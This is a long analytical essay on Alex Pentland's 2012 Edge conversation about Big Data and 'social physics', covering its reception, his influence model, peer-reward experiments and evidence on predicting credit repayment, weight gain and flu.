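# Alex Pentland's 2012 Edge Conversation "Reinventing Society in the Wake of Big Data"

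## What did Pentland say in the 2012 conversation, and how was it received?

On 30 August 2012, Edge.org published a 24-minute video of Alex "Sandy" Pentland, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with an edited transcript. In *Reinventing Society in the Wake of Big Data*, Pentland (2012) argued that phone companies, banks and other firms now held records of human behaviour detailed enough for a new science of society to grow out of them. He thought institutions built on that science would work far better than the existing ones, but that the same records could serve a tyranny, so individuals had to control the data about themselves.

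John Brockman, a New York literary agent, runs Edge, where he publishes long conversations with scientists and technologists. The transcript includes only Pentland's words and omits anything Brockman asked, which may be why some changes of subject are abrupt. It has an untitled opening followed by five titled parts, which cover the design of systems, Adam Smith and Karl Marx, the data-driven society, who owns the data, and what happens to organisations that keep their data to themselves.

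Pentland uses the phrases "social physics", "micro-patterns" and "New Deal on Data" in the conversation. Two of his best-known phrases, "idea flow" and "nervous system", don't appear in the transcript; they come from his other writing of the period. He also says "data breadcrumbs" rather than the more familiar "digital breadcrumbs".

### Pentland in 2012

Pentland was about sixty and held a chair at the MIT Media Lab, where he directed the Human Dynamics Laboratory. American Scientist's *Alex (Sandy) Pentland*, a biography from before the conversation, credits him with co-founding more than a dozen companies. He first became known for wearable computers. In the 1980s and 1990s he worked on portable displays, cameras and health monitors, and his former student Thad Starner went on to lead Google's Glass project, a computer in a glasses frame, according to the ScienceWriters meeting's *Alex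 Pentland*. In the conversation, Pentland says this work taught him that the device mattered less than the data it gathered about people, and that mobile phones were going to gather more of that data than anything else.

Others shared this conviction. In *Life in the network*, published in the journal *Science*, Lazer, Pentland and colleagues (2009) had already announced the coming of "computational social science", the study of society through the records people leave in their daily dealings. Pentland had also become a regular at the World Economic Forum, whose annual meeting in Davos brings together heads of companies and governments. MIT Sloan's *Sandy Pentland*, a slightly later biography, lists him as co-leader of the Forum's initiatives on Big Data and personal data and as a founding member of advisory boards for Nissan, Motorola Mobility and the phone company Telefónica. When he reports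 in the talk what phone companies and banks will agree to, he is mostly passing on what he heard from people in these circles.

Pentland opens by mentioning, with slight embarrassment, that a list in *Forbes* named him one of the world's seven most powerful data scientists. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly chose the list himself, and GovLoop's *The World's 7 Most Powerful Data Scientists* points out that ten people share the seven places. O'Reilly praised Pentland for drawing insights about behaviour from sensors and location data, and for opening a discussion of the loss of privacy this involves.

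### The argument, step by step

Pentland begins by defining Big Data as large records of what people do, such as where a phone has been or what a card has paid for. He leaves out Facebook posts, Google searches and companies' internal process data. People use Facebook, he says, to show what they would like others to think, "edited according to the standards of the day", whereas they leave digital breadcrumbs, the traces of their movements, calls and purchases in company records, without composing them for anyone. This contrast fits posts better than searches, which nobody types for an audience, and he gives no other reason for excluding searches. He says scientists can use the breadcrumbs to tell whether a person will repay a loan or is likely to develop diabetes, even though neither fact is in the data.

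Pentland argues that people pick up their habits, and their sense of what is normal, from those around them. An analyst who sees some of a person's behaviour can therefore infer the rest by looking at the crowd that person belongs to. For this reason, he thinks researchers should study the connections between people. His main examples are financial bubbles and the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. He describes such events as failures in systems of people, communications and decisions, and he complains that complexity science and web science, which had tried to explain them, left out the people. He and his MIT colleague Asu Ozdaglar had just founded a Center for Connection Science and Engineering to include people in the study of these systems.

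Pentland then raises a problem with his own approach. In a data set of many millions of records, almost any comparison will pass a test of statistical significance, because even a trivial difference exceeds what chance would usually produce. For example, the data might show that people who drive to work on Mondays get more flu. The driving may cause the flu, or the link may be accidental, and the usual analysis does not show which. He concludes that the scientific method "as we normally use it no longer works" and that researchers must run experiments in the real world. He adds that managers also have to understand a connection before they build on it, and he doubts that even the specialists do. He cites an estimate, without giving a source, that 70 to 80 percent of published results in machine learning are probably wrong because of overfitting, which means that the researchers fitted a model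 to the accidents of one data set, so it would fail on the next.

If, as this passage suggests, only experiments on a living society can separate causes from coincidences, then the rest of the argument requires someone to run experiments on people. The transcript includes a good deal about people's consent to sharing data, but nothing about their consent to being experimented on.

Pentland's largest claim is that Smith and Marx "were wrong", though he immediately adds that they had half the answers. They reasoned about markets and classes, he says, which are averages. Those averages are made up of millions of small transactions between individuals, with patterns that can't be seen in the totals. He calls these patterns micro-patterns and holds them responsible for the flash crash and the Arab Spring. He calls the study of them "social physics", in which the particles are "the you and me",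 and compares the change to the arrival of writing or general education.

Pentland then turns to the public benefits of sharing data. He argues that if health authorities could watch people's behaviour in real time, they could tell when each person was falling ill, follow influenza from one person to the next, and stop it. Planners who could see how people move about could design cities that use less energy. He says that he "just showed some examples" of the work on mobility, but none appear in the printed text. The obstacle is the data silo, a store of data that one organisation holds and others cannot use. Pentland acknowledges that nobody can use data in a silo "either for evil or for the public good", so opening silos removes a protection that he needs to replace.

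Pentland would instead give individuals control over their data. A phone company could keep copies to provide services the customer has asked for, and a merchant would have some right to the record of a sale, but the individual would have the final say over what happens to the data. He says this is "not exactly the same as legal ownership". Under this arrangement, which he calls the New Deal on Data, the data would become an asset that people could share in return for something of value. He reports "surprisingly little" opposition. He says banks, phone companies and medical companies hold the most valuable data but are kept from exploiting it by regulation, so they would gladly give customers control in return for the chance to make them offers. The main resisters are Facebook and Google, which grew without regulation, but he thinks they are slowly coming to accept the idea.

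Pentland's argument ends with a forecast that organisations that share data and serve people will offer better services at lower cost than those that try to own the customer or control the citizen. Competition, he says, will then tend to dissolve organisations with "hard information boundaries", and he expects this to weaken both the state and big organisations.

### The warnings, and what the optimism rests on

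Pentland says the ability to foresee market movements and revolutions, "and even control them", is "Promethean fire" that can be used for good or bad. He says George Orwell was not creative enough when he wrote *1984*, and later calls him "an unimaginative third stringer". In his view, Orwell had not realised that an observer can work out how people will vote or react to a change of regulation by watching the patterns in which they interact. Someone could use that knowledge to build "the real evil empire", and Pentland takes it for granted that some people will try.

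Pentland gives two reasons why central control would be difficult. First, the most efficient and robust computer systems tend to have no centre, so a dictator would have no single place to seize and would have to go "to every house". Second, a society that runs on shared data gives individuals some transparency and choice, which he believes works against central control. He adds that government policy seemed to be moving in the right direction. He says that people must debate whom the data-driven world would be for, since that is a matter of values, but offers the reassurance that he found most participants at Davos to be advocates for the poor. This reassurance rests on his impression of a setting he had reason to like.

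The steps in Pentland's argument do not all depend on one another. Someone who thought Smith and Marx were entirely right could still accept his proposal on data rights, which requires only that the records reveal a great deal about people. The promised benefits require much more. Micro-patterns must exist, analysts must be able to tell causes from coincidences, and enough people must share their data. On the last condition, Pentland says only that people "will willingly share" if companies treat their data responsibly. His forecast about organisations rests on the efficiency of distributed systems, and he names no organisation that had lost out in the way he predicts.

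Pentland's defence against the evil empire relies on individual choice, but his account of why the data are so revealing gives a reason to doubt that such choice will protect people very much. If an analyst can infer a person's behaviour from that of the crowd, then somebody who withholds her own data gains little privacy as long as her neighbours share theirs. Pentland does not discuss this conflict.

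### The reception in 2012 and 2013

The early notices were friendly and mostly quoted Pentland. In Xconomy's *MIT Media Lab’s Sandy Pentland on the Future of Our Big-Data Society*, which Edge logged on 11 September 2012, the journalist Gregory Huang called the piece the most enlightening of the recent articles he had read on the subject. He credited Pentland with working through privacy and ownership rather than merely hyping it, as others did. Two of his three "takeaways" are almost entirely in Pentland's words. In the other, Huang adds his own view that control of the data would help decide which technology giants won.

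Edge printed no replies from other contributors beneath the transcript. Brockman (2012), in *Computational Social Science*, gathered the conversation on a special page with talks by the network scientist Albert-László Barabási, the physician and sociologist Nicholas Christakis and others, as signs of a new field. This grouping shaped how people read it. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Social Sciences Revolution* (2012), an approving blog post of 28 September, placed Pentland beside Barabási's question of whether data could let someone control a social or economic system, and suggested that a new political philosophy might follow. The post took its Pentland quotation from Edge's introductory blurb, which flattens "to predict them, and even control them" to "to predict and control them". A press item that Edge recorded in 2016, *Controversy about big data for social sciences*, still quoted the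 blurb.

The GovLab, a research group on governance, published its *Reinventing Society in the Wake of Big Data* on 3 October 2012. The piece is also mainly a summary, but it describes the dangers more concretely than Pentland had. Its examples are predictions of a couple's divorce or a person's sexuality, and strangers obtaining a dated record of everywhere someone has been. It also mentions, to illustrate what such data can do, that political campaigns calculate how likely each voter is to support them.

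The same example came up at a meeting on data-driven societies that Pentland hosted at the Media Lab early in 2013. *The New York Times* covered the meeting, and in the extract that Edge (2013) preserved on 25 February, the reporter wrote that Pentland had "put his intellectual stake in the ground" with the Edge talk. According to ETCentric's *Meeting of the Minds* (2013), which quotes the newspaper at length, the former communications regulator Reed Hundt pointed to the Obama campaign's skill in finding likely supporters and getting them to vote. Hundt presented this as a success, whereas in the conversation, knowing how people will vote is part of the description of the evil empire. Another participant held that "information over time wins out", which the reporter took to mean that data would gradually reduce bias and make policy more of a science. That goes further than the conversation,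 where Pentland left it to public debate to decide whom the new society should serve.

Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, wrote the fullest of the sympathetic accounts in March 2013. Most of it is paraphrase and long quotation, but he adds his own argument about the comparison with physics. He argued that averages work well for electrons or car tyres because one is much like another, whereas each person combines the traits of many different groups. He therefore thought it unfair to mark someone as a financial or security risk based on a few attributes, when fuller knowledge might lead to a different decision. This is a reasonable point, though the remedy is to collect still more data about the person. He also noted that in 2011 Pentland had founded a non-profit, the Institute for Data Driven Design, to write contracts and software that would give individuals control over their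 data.

Three readers objected in comments beneath the post, and they offered more argument than most of the published notices. Charles McGowen doubted that evidence would change how people think, since they seldom give up deep beliefs without some emotional shock. Bud Byrd asked whether people would keep following the pattern of their past connections. He wrote that people connect, disconnect and reconnect, and that an observer could keep up only by monitoring them more intrusively than a free society should accept. He hoped the public would demand laws against such monitoring. Armen Hovanessian asked why universities needed a new discipline when operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations run, had existed for decades. Byrd's objection bears most directly on Pentland's argument, because it ties the accuracy of the predictions to the amount of surveillance.

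Some of the sharper criticism of Pentland from these years is about other texts. *No Sandy Pentland lets not optimize the status quo* (2014), on Cathy O'Neil's blog mathbabe, attacks his later book *Social Physics*. Durusau (2012), in *[T]he [God]father of Google Glass?*, replied to an October 2012 interview in which Pentland repeated several of the same claims. Patrick Durusau, who wrote about data integration, thought a consumer privacy bill offered little comfort in a country with secret courts and imprisonment without charge. He added that if people ran their lives through a single device, governments would find it cheaper to watch them than to hire spies. The Edge conversation is open to the same complaint, since the bargain it describes is between customers and companies.

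The one openly hostile reply to the conversation itself came from a British blog on 30 April 2013. The View from Cullingworth's *Hubris, "Big Data" and the new totalitarianism* (2013) is a few paragraphs long and treats the hope of building better social systems as a claim that computers will reveal how society should be organised. A reader added that such things had been tried before and had left tens of millions dead. The blogger had probably not read the transcript, because both quotations match Wladawsky-Berger's exactly, including the "says Pentland" in the middle of one and the ellipsis in the other. The ellipsis omits Pentland's statement that Big Data "can be used for good or bad". The post's only argument about method is that mining a large data set had once turned up evidence for horoscopes as a marketing guide. Pentland had himself warned about false correlations of this kind.

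## How would data on individuals explain and steer a whole society?

Pentland complains that Smith and Marx worked with averages, which do lose information. Suppose each of a thousand traders has a one in ten chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, about a hundred sell every day and the market barely moves. If they all copy one another, nobody sells on most days, but on about one day in ten all thousand sell at once. Both markets average a hundred sellers a day in the long run, but the second keeps crashing, and the only difference between them is who copies whom.

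Pentland expects micro-patterns to supply "the other 50 percent of the story", but he measures neither half, so the figure is rhetorical. He also gives no evidence for his two examples, the flash crash and the Arab Spring. He cites no trading records, phone records or studies of either event, and he doesn't describe the pattern that supposedly produced them. To support the first example, someone would have to show that traders and their programs caused the plunge by reacting to one another, and that the same volume of selling would have done less damage without those reactions. For the second, records of who was in touch with whom would have to explain the spread of the protests better than food prices, unemployment or police violence do.

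Pentland returned to the claim in an October 2013 *Scientific American* article, "How Big Data Can Transform Society for the Better". He says there that his laboratory can begin to explain financial crashes and political upsets. He supports the claim about crashes with a study of amateur traders but offers no evidence for the claim about political upsets.

### The nervous system as a control loop

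Pentland says little in the conversation about how anyone would use micro-patterns to run a society. He had worked that out elsewhere, with the image of a nervous system for society. Pentland (2009), in *Reality Mining of Mobile Communications*, a chapter for a World Economic Forum report, described mobile phones, traffic systems and security sensors as the eyes and ears of a "world-spanning living organism". His examples were mostly of sensing, such as how phone networks could show where people went in an emergency or which neighbourhoods lacked social services.

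Pentland (2011), in *Society's Nervous System*, described a loop in which a system senses what people are doing, combines the observations with models of what they will want and how they will react, uses the predictions to adjust itself, and then senses again. With road traffic, for example, phones report how fast cars are moving. A model predicts how many drivers will want a certain road at five o'clock, and the system changes the signals or suggests other routes. It also has to predict how drivers will react, because they will jam a suggested side street if they all take it. Pentland contrasted this with the networks that cities built in the nineteenth century for water, food and transport. In a conference abstract, *Building a Nervous System for Society*, Pentland (2011) wrote that most of society's functions still followed the model of centralised water systems.

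He thought that much of the sensing and many of the controls already existed, but that the models of demand and reaction were missing. He chose not to discuss the control actions because they would depend on the details of each future system, which leaves a gap in a paper about control.

A control loop also needs a target, as a thermostat needs a temperature setting. Pentland proposed "social efficiency", which means that whatever profits one person also profits everyone else. He took the idea from Smith's "invisible hand", though a year later he told Edge that Smith was wrong. He didn't want to rely on open markets to achieve it, because he thought companies and governments with more computing power would outwit individuals. He suggested that where most people are well off, the condition of the poorest could serve as the measure of a society, which is a political choice that many people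 would make differently.

### The influence model

To fill the gap in the middle of the loop, Pentland proposed the influence model, which he and his students had been developing for about ten years. The model starts with a set of people, each in one of a few states, such as talking or silent. Software infers each person's state from signals, such as sound, that a badge or phone picks up.

Each person's next state may depend on the last state of everyone in the group. A complete description would need a separate entry for every combination of states, and for 23 people with two states each there are about 8.4 million combinations. The influence model gets by with far fewer numbers, because it treats people one pair at a time:

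P(person i's next state, given everyone's last state) = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ × P(person i's next state, given person j's last state)

The weight Rᵢⱼ is the strength of j's influence on i. Person i is included among the j's, and the weights on each person sum to 1. Consider a woman who did not exercise yesterday, though her friend did. Based only on her own last state, the probability that she exercises today is 0.2, and based only on her friend's, it is 0.9. If her own past has a weight of 0.7 and her friend's has 0.3, the model gives a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41. Because the friend's weight is 0.3, nothing the friend does can change the probability by more than 0.3.

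Software estimates the weights from recorded behaviour, and researchers read the table of weights as a map of who influences whom. *Modeling Dynamical Influence in Human Interaction* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2010), which Pentland co-wrote, lets the model switch between several tables, since people may defer to different colleagues on different topics. But within each step the model still adds up the contributions, so it can't properly represent someone who ignores one friend's example but acts once two friends have set it, and crowds may well contain many such people.

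Pan and colleagues also define "influence" more narrowly than in ordinary speech, as a statistical dependence of one person's state on another's earlier state. They acknowledge that people choose their contacts, which makes it hard to infer influence from similar behaviour, and that their method shares the limits of all observational studies of networks. They argue that the order of events makes other explanations less likely, but it does not rule them out. When researchers applied the model to phone data from 80 people at MIT, using "work" and "home" as the two states, the model's weights matched the organisational ties between them. Pentland attributed this to close colleagues influencing each other's schedules, but people who share a timetable would produce much the same match without any influence.

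His main evidence that the weights mean something is a test on 23 people who wore badges that recorded their conversations. He reported that a person's influence in the model correlated with their centrality in the social network at r = 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The figure appears to come from Choudhury and Basu's *Modeling Conversational Dynamics as a Mixed-Memory Markov Process*, a study of 23 people in an MIT laboratory building. They estimated how far each person's turn-taking habits shaped the turn-taking in a conversation. Including the partner's habits reduced the model's mismatch with the observed turns by 32 percent on average. They then compared each person's total influence across 80 conversations with their "betweenness", or how often they lie on the shortest path between two other people in the network.

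The correlation was 0.90, or 0.92 by rank order, but both figures leave out one participant. She coordinated the experiment and had talked to many of the others, which made her look more central than she normally was. With her included, the correlation fell to 0.48 and was no longer significant at the usual threshold. The reason for leaving her out is sensible, but a result that depends so much on one person needs repeating on a larger group. Pentland's paper does not mention the exclusion.

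Even if the 0.92 figure is right, it shows only that people who set the rhythm of a conversation also tend to connect others. Choudhury and Basu took both measures from the same recordings, and neither measures whether anyone changed their mind or behaviour afterwards. Central people may influence others, or people may give way in conversation to those who are already central.

### From influence to idea flow

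In his slides *Social Physics and the Data Driven Society*, Pentland (2012) used the influence model to forecast how habits spread. The method first learns the weights from past behaviour. It then estimates each person's chance of adopting something, such as a new phone app, by adding up the weights of the contacts who have already adopted it and allowing for how susceptible the person is. Repeating the calculation across the network gives the probability that the habit reaches a certain share of the population. Pentland called this probability idea flow. The method rests on the claim that people learn mostly from examples and seldom from argument, a balance Pentland put at 90 to 10.

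Pentland also used the term more loosely, for the patterns of contact that he thought helped ideas to spread. In Scientific American he named two, engagement and exploration. Engagement is the share of possible exchanges between group members that regularly take place. A team of five has ten possible pairs, so if six pairs talk regularly, its engagement is 0.6. Exploration is how much members bring in new ideas from outside the group. By the 2014 book *Social Physics*, idea flow had become the central term. A reviewer in the Stanford Social Innovation Review summed it up as the way behaviours and beliefs spread across a web of relationships.

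The badges, however, record contact, so an office where people gossip all day could score as high on engagement as one where they teach each other useful methods. The researchers have to infer from the results that ideas were flowing.

Pentland's estimates of how much these patterns matter vary between works. In 2009, he wrote that they could account for more than 30 percent of the differences in productivity between parts of the same company and up to 40 percent of the differences in creative output. In 2011, he raised this to "almost half" of the variation in performance within a corporation, regardless of what the messages contained. In the 2012 slides, engagement accounts for 30 percent and exploration for 10 percent in a study of white-collar workers, and Pentland then gives 40 percent as typical.

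These figures do not all measure the same outcome. The 30 and the 10 may add up to the 40, but Pentland offers no calculation for "almost half". If a pattern accounts for 40 percent of the variation in performance between groups, its correlation with performance is about 0.63. That is a strong relationship, but it does not mean that a manager who improves the pattern will get 40 percent more work done. Groups may also talk more because they are succeeding.

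A trial at a Bank of America call centre is better evidence on this point because it changed the pattern. Employees had been taking their coffee breaks one at a time, and Pentland persuaded the manager to let them take breaks together. According to Pentland, engagement rose by 30 percent, stress fell by 20 percent, and the bank gained $15 million a year. Neither the slides nor the article gives results for a similar centre that kept the old schedule, so it's hard to know how much of the gain came from the new schedule.

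Pentland's work on eToro, a website where amateur investors can see and copy each other's trades, comes closest to supporting what he said about bubbles. He and Yaniv Altshuler found that when traders became too closely connected, the same ideas kept circulating and their returns fell. They gave a small number of traders coupons to look at a wider range of other people's trades, and Pentland reported in Scientific American that the profitability of all the social traders rose by more than 6 percent. This suggests that patterns of copying affect returns in at least one market, but it does not explain the flash crash.

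### Paying people for what their friends do

Pentland's boldest idea for steering behaviour was to reward people for what their friends did. *Inducing Peer Pressure to Promote Cooperation*, by Mani, Rahwan and Pentland, sets out the theory. A person who drives a polluting car enjoys all the benefit while everybody shares the harm. Governments usually respond by taxing the driver or subsidising a cleaner car. Mani and colleagues proposed paying the driver's friends when the driver pollutes less, which gives them a reason to press for the change. They proved that, under their assumptions, rewarding individuals directly costs at least twice as much as rewarding their peers. One assumption is that peer pressure is hard enough to apply that people apply too little of it unprompted, but easy enough that they apply some. In their example of 100 electricity users with ten peers each, direct rewards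 cost 3,995 units and peer rewards 1,095.

Aharony, Pan and colleagues (2011), in *The Social fMRI*, tested the idea on young families living near a university. From October to December 2010, 108 volunteers carried phones that measured how much they moved, and 97 stayed to the end. Every three days each could earn up to $5, depending on how that person's activity, or a friend's, compared with the week before. The researchers divided them into three groups:

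- The control group (16 people at the end) saw their own progress and earned money for their own activity.
- The peer-view group (40 people) also saw the progress of two "buddies", but still earned money for their own activity.
- The peer-reward group (41 people) saw two buddies' progress and earned money only for what those buddies did.

Nobody had a spouse as a buddy, and no two people were each other's buddies. In the last 20 days, average activity was 3.2 percent above its starting level in the control group, 5.5 percent above it in the peer-view group and 10.4 percent above it in the peer-reward group. The researchers divided each group's rise in activity score by the average reward in dollars, which gave efficiencies of 0.012, 0.0253 and 0.0416. The peer-reward group's efficiency was about 3.5 times the control group's, and Pentland presented this ratio in his slides as the advantage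 of social incentives over standard ones.

The control group is a weak base for that ratio because it had only 16 people, and their rise in activity was too small to distinguish from chance. If they had improved by 0.06 points on the activity scale instead of 0.037, the ratio would have fallen from 3.5 to about 2. The two social groups together were also slightly more active than the controls before the experiment began.

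The comparison between the two social groups matters more for Pentland's theory. Letting people see their friends' progress doubled the efficiency without changing who got the money. Paying the friends raised it further, but the additional difference was not statistically significant. When Aharony and colleagues split the groups by friendship, peer rewards worked better for people whose two buddies were both close friends or both strangers, while peer viewing worked better for people with one of each. They thought this might mean that some behaviour spreads only when several contacts reinforce it, an effect that the additive influence model handles badly.

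Later accounts presented the results more confidently. Mani and colleagues wrote that peer rewards had produced a significantly larger increase than both alternatives, although the original tests found no significant difference between the two social groups. In Scientific American, Pentland described the method as "up to four times as efficient as traditional methods" and extended the claim to saving energy.

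### Class, power and control

Most of the published criticism is of Pentland's 2014 book. The technology writer Nicholas Carr reviewed it in *The Limits of Social Engineering* (MIT Technology Review, 2014), and neither he nor the two other reviewers discussed here mention the conversation. Much of what they object to was already in the conversation, though Pentland expressed some of it differently. He treated class as half of the explanation there, but in the book, as Carr quotes it, he calls political and economic classes "oversimplified stereotypes of a fluid and overlapping matrix of peer groups".

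Carr accepted that peers shape much of what people do, but he asked where the peer groups come from. People choose their friends within limits set by where they live, how much money they have and what they look like, and history, politics and prejudice have shaped those limits. He argued that a model that takes the existing pattern of influence as given will encourage planners to "optimize the status quo rather than challenge it". This objection applies to the influence model, which estimates its weights from past behaviour and does not explain why one person has useful contacts and another does not.

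Some of the work from Pentland's own laboratory supports Carr. In 2009, Pentland published a chart in which British regions with less varied communication were also more deprived, and he called such places "information ghettos". He hoped that governments would use the information to direct services to them, so he was not defending the status quo. But if poverty causes isolation, encouraging people to mix more would treat a symptom. Aharony and colleagues studied the finances and social contacts of the young families and reported that the causality may run in that direction, the opposite of what earlier researchers had proposed. Carr goes too far if he means that social physics must preserve existing inequalities, since a planner could use the same data to reduce them. But somebody would have to choose that goal for reasons outside the model.

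The Stanford Social Innovation Review was more admiring, and praised the breadth and ingenuity of the research. Its reviewer noted that Auguste Comte, the founder of modern sociology, had used the name "social physics" in the nineteenth century, and that social scientists had since lost faith in universal laws of society. The reviewer wondered whether Pentland's version was a science or an ideology, and preferred to treat the physics as a metaphor. People respond to what others tell them, so the structure of their contacts can explain only part of their behavior. This objection applies most strongly to Pentland's claim that patterns matter whatever the messages contain.

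Lee Rainie, who reviewed the book in *A New Social Science* for Issues in Science and Technology, liked it even more and called Pentland arguably the Isaac Newton of the field. He agreed that peer groups often explain behaviour better than income does, but questioned whether the same laws would hold for young and old, for different ethnic groups, and for rich and poor. The exercise experiment can't be used to settle that question, because its volunteers were couples with at least one partner affiliated with a university. Rainie also reported some sceptics' fear that managers and officials would apply the findings by formula and steer people as much as liberate them.

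Control is the main subject of Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Risse (2023), in *Securing the Enlightenment for Digital Lifeworlds*, explains her term "instrumentarian power" as the use of technology to learn ever more about individuals, so that their behaviour becomes predictable and therefore profitable. Hafermalz, in *Book Review*, reads her as showing that advertisers and advocates of "people analytics" aim to determine behaviour with personal data. Breckenridge (2020), who considers her claims overblown, sees the book as essentially a lament over the return of B. F. Skinner's ideas, which explained behaviour by rewards and punishments. Carr had already compared social physics to behaviourism.

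Pentland's vocabulary makes the comparison easy. One of his slides is titled "Behavior Shaping By Social Influence", and in the conversation he talks of controlling revolutions. Unlike the companies Zuboff describes, he wants people to agree to the use of their data, and in both 2009 and 2011 he preferred analysing anonymous groups to analysing individuals. Peer rewards fit badly with that preference, because somebody has to know what each person did and who their friends are. Everyone in the exercise experiment had volunteered, but a city that paid residents to make their neighbours save electricity might never ask the neighbours. Mani and colleagues let the peers choose how to persuade, and their examples range from helpful advice to slashing the tyres of a neighbour's new SUV. They warn that pressure can provoke retaliation and that peer monitoring may be too invasive.

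Pentland had conceded several limits before the reviewers raised them. In 2011, he described the science of modelling human behaviour as "in its infancy" and said that nobody yet fully understood how to design social systems that would meet his goals. In the book, he admits "an irreducible kernel of uncertainty", because social physics leaves out conscious thought, and Carr quotes the passage. The concession most damaging to the conversation is in his 2012 slides, where he writes that Big Data is good for interpolation but not for extrapolation. It can fill in gaps within the range of what has already happened, but it is a poor guide to anything outside that range, and the flash crash and the Arab Spring were both well outside it.

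## Do the claims about prediction and scientific method hold up?

When Pentland says he can see some of a person's behaviour and infer the rest, he is describing interpolation, the task he thought Big Data was good for. An analyst records part of what many people do, finds those who behave like the person in question, and uses their records to estimate what is unknown about that person. Suppose a lender has Anna's phone records but doesn't know whether she repays her debts. It finds 100 past borrowers who used their phones much as she does, and 20 of them defaulted, compared with 11 in every 100 borrowers overall. Anna is more likely than the average borrower to default, but she will still probably repay.

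The lender can do this only because it already knows which earlier borrowers defaulted. Pentland's remark that an analyst can learn things "not explicitly in the data" is true of Anna's record alone, but not of all the borrowers' records taken together.

Pentland says such predictions are accurate because people pick up habits from those around them. But the 100 borrowers may never have met Anna or each other. They may use their phones in similar ways because they have similar jobs and get paid on the same days. Accurate predictions would therefore not show that he is right about social influence.

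### Loan repayment

Loans are Pentland's best example. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2017) studied 7,068 customers of a South American phone company who had switched from prepaid plans to monthly bills. The switch gave each customer about $30 of credit a month, and 11 percent defaulted, meaning they fell more than 15 days behind. From call and text records made before the switch, the researchers computed about 5,500 indicators, such as how regularly people used their phones and how far they travelled. They ignored who a customer's contacts were because they hesitated to let a person's chances of a loan depend on their friends.

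They measured accuracy by the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Among customers with credit histories, the phone models scored between 0.61 and 0.76, and models that used credit bureau records scored between 0.51 and 0.57. If the company had accepted only the half of these customers rated safer, the default rate would have been 9.7 percent using the bureau's records and 8.3 percent using the most cautious phone model. That difference would be useful to a lender with many customers, but it is much less than knowing "whether you are the sort of person who will pay back loans", as Pentland put it. The bureau's records were also a weak comparison because many of its files were nearly empty.

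The models also became less accurate over time. When Björkegren and Grissen trained them on earlier customers and tested them on later ones, the score of one standard model fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Scores changed less for models that compared customers only with others who had switched in the same week. These started lower, at 0.62 and 0.63, but scored 0.64 and 0.59 on the later customers. Every phone model still outperformed the bureau's records. Pentland was right that lenders would find such phone data useful. The phone company later adopted a similar system, and in Kenya, where lenders were already scoring people by their use of mobile money, 27 percent of the population had taken out a digital loan by 2018.

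Pentland later worked on the question himself, using card payments. In *Money Walks*, Singh, Bozkaya and Pentland (2015) measured how widely 10,000 randomly sampled customers of a large bank spread their shopping over places and times, how much of it they did in their favourite places, and how steady these habits were. Models built on these measures were 30 to 49 percent better than models built on demographic measures such as age, sex and education at identifying customers who overspent, paid late or got into financial trouble. Singh and colleagues call this predicting future difficulties, but they measured overspending over the same three months as the shopping, and counted financial trouble from those months as well as the following three. They also wrote that no publicly reported study had yet used detailed records of current shopping to predict financial outcomes, although Pentland had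 told Edge three years earlier that scientists could do something very similar.

An improvement of 30 to 49 percent is also far below what Pentland had claimed earlier. In his 2011 paper on society's nervous system, he wrote that grouping people by behaviour typically gave "between 5 and 10 times the accuracy" of demographics in predicting disease risk, financial risk, consumer preferences and political views. He cited the "Technology tab" of a 2008 website for Sense Networks, a company he helped found, as he discloses in the acknowledgements. The figure in the 2012 slides is 4 times, again with no supporting study.

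Neither source defines accuracy, and the ordinary meaning, the percentage of predictions that are right, doesn't fit the claim. A method could be five times as accurate as demographics in that sense only if demographics were right at most 20 percent of the time, and a coin toss does better than that on a yes-or-no question. Pentland may have meant the improvement over guessing, or the concentration of some type of customer in a group, but he doesn't say. The company's groups also weren't purely behavioural. MIT Technology Review (2009) reported that Sense Networks sorted city dwellers into 20 "tribes" using their movements, the addresses of businesses, and demographic data from the census, so the comparison was partly between demographics alone and demographics combined with other data.

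### Diabetes and flu

The evidence on diabetes is much thinner. In his 2011 paper, Pentland gives diabetes as an example of a disease whose risk can be predicted well from behavioural groupings, citing the same website. One of his 2012 slides has the word "diabetes" on it but no figures.

His group did publish a study of weight gain, which can contribute to diabetes. In *Sensing the ‘Health State’ of our Society*, Madan, Cebrian and colleagues (2011) gave phones to 70 residents of a student dormitory and logged which other phones came near. They compared changes in each student's body mass index (weight relative to height) with the student's exposure to others who had gained weight. The proportion of a student's contacts who had gained weight explained 38 percent of the variation. This was the best of several measures. Time spent with such people explained 24 percent and the number of encounters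 10 percent. Contact with close friends showed no significant relationship. Students who eat in the same places may gain weight together without influencing one another. The study also did not forecast anything, because the contacts and the weight gain came from the same period.

Pentland's biggest promise is about flu. He expected behavioural data to show first who was falling ill and then who had caught it from whom. Madan, Cebrian and colleagues had tried something like the first part in the same dormitory between February and April 2009, and reported the results in *Social Sensing for Epidimiological Behavior Change* (2010). The students answered daily questions about their symptoms, and an epidemiologist identified twelve cases of flu from the answers. Students with a fever or flu moved around less, while those with a runny nose made more calls and sent more texts. Software trained on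 such differences recognised between 60 and 90 percent of the days with symptoms, depending on the illness.

That would be less useful in practice than it sounds, because flu is rare even in flu season. The students had it in only 54 of the 2,283 daily reports analysed. Software that recognised 80 percent of the flu days and 80 percent of the other days would raise 43 correct alarms and 446 false ones, so about one alarm in eleven would be right. A program that always predicted "no flu" would be right nearly 98 percent of the time, which is why Madan and colleagues warned against judging their system by its overall accuracy of 60 to 80 percent.

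They did not trace who infected whom, which would have been hard with their phones because these detected other phones up to about 125 feet away indoors, often in other rooms. According to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Study employs cell phones to help track flu on campus*, in a later study with phones, the friends of sick students were more likely to fall ill, as expected with flu. The researchers' main difficulty was collecting and cleaning so much data.

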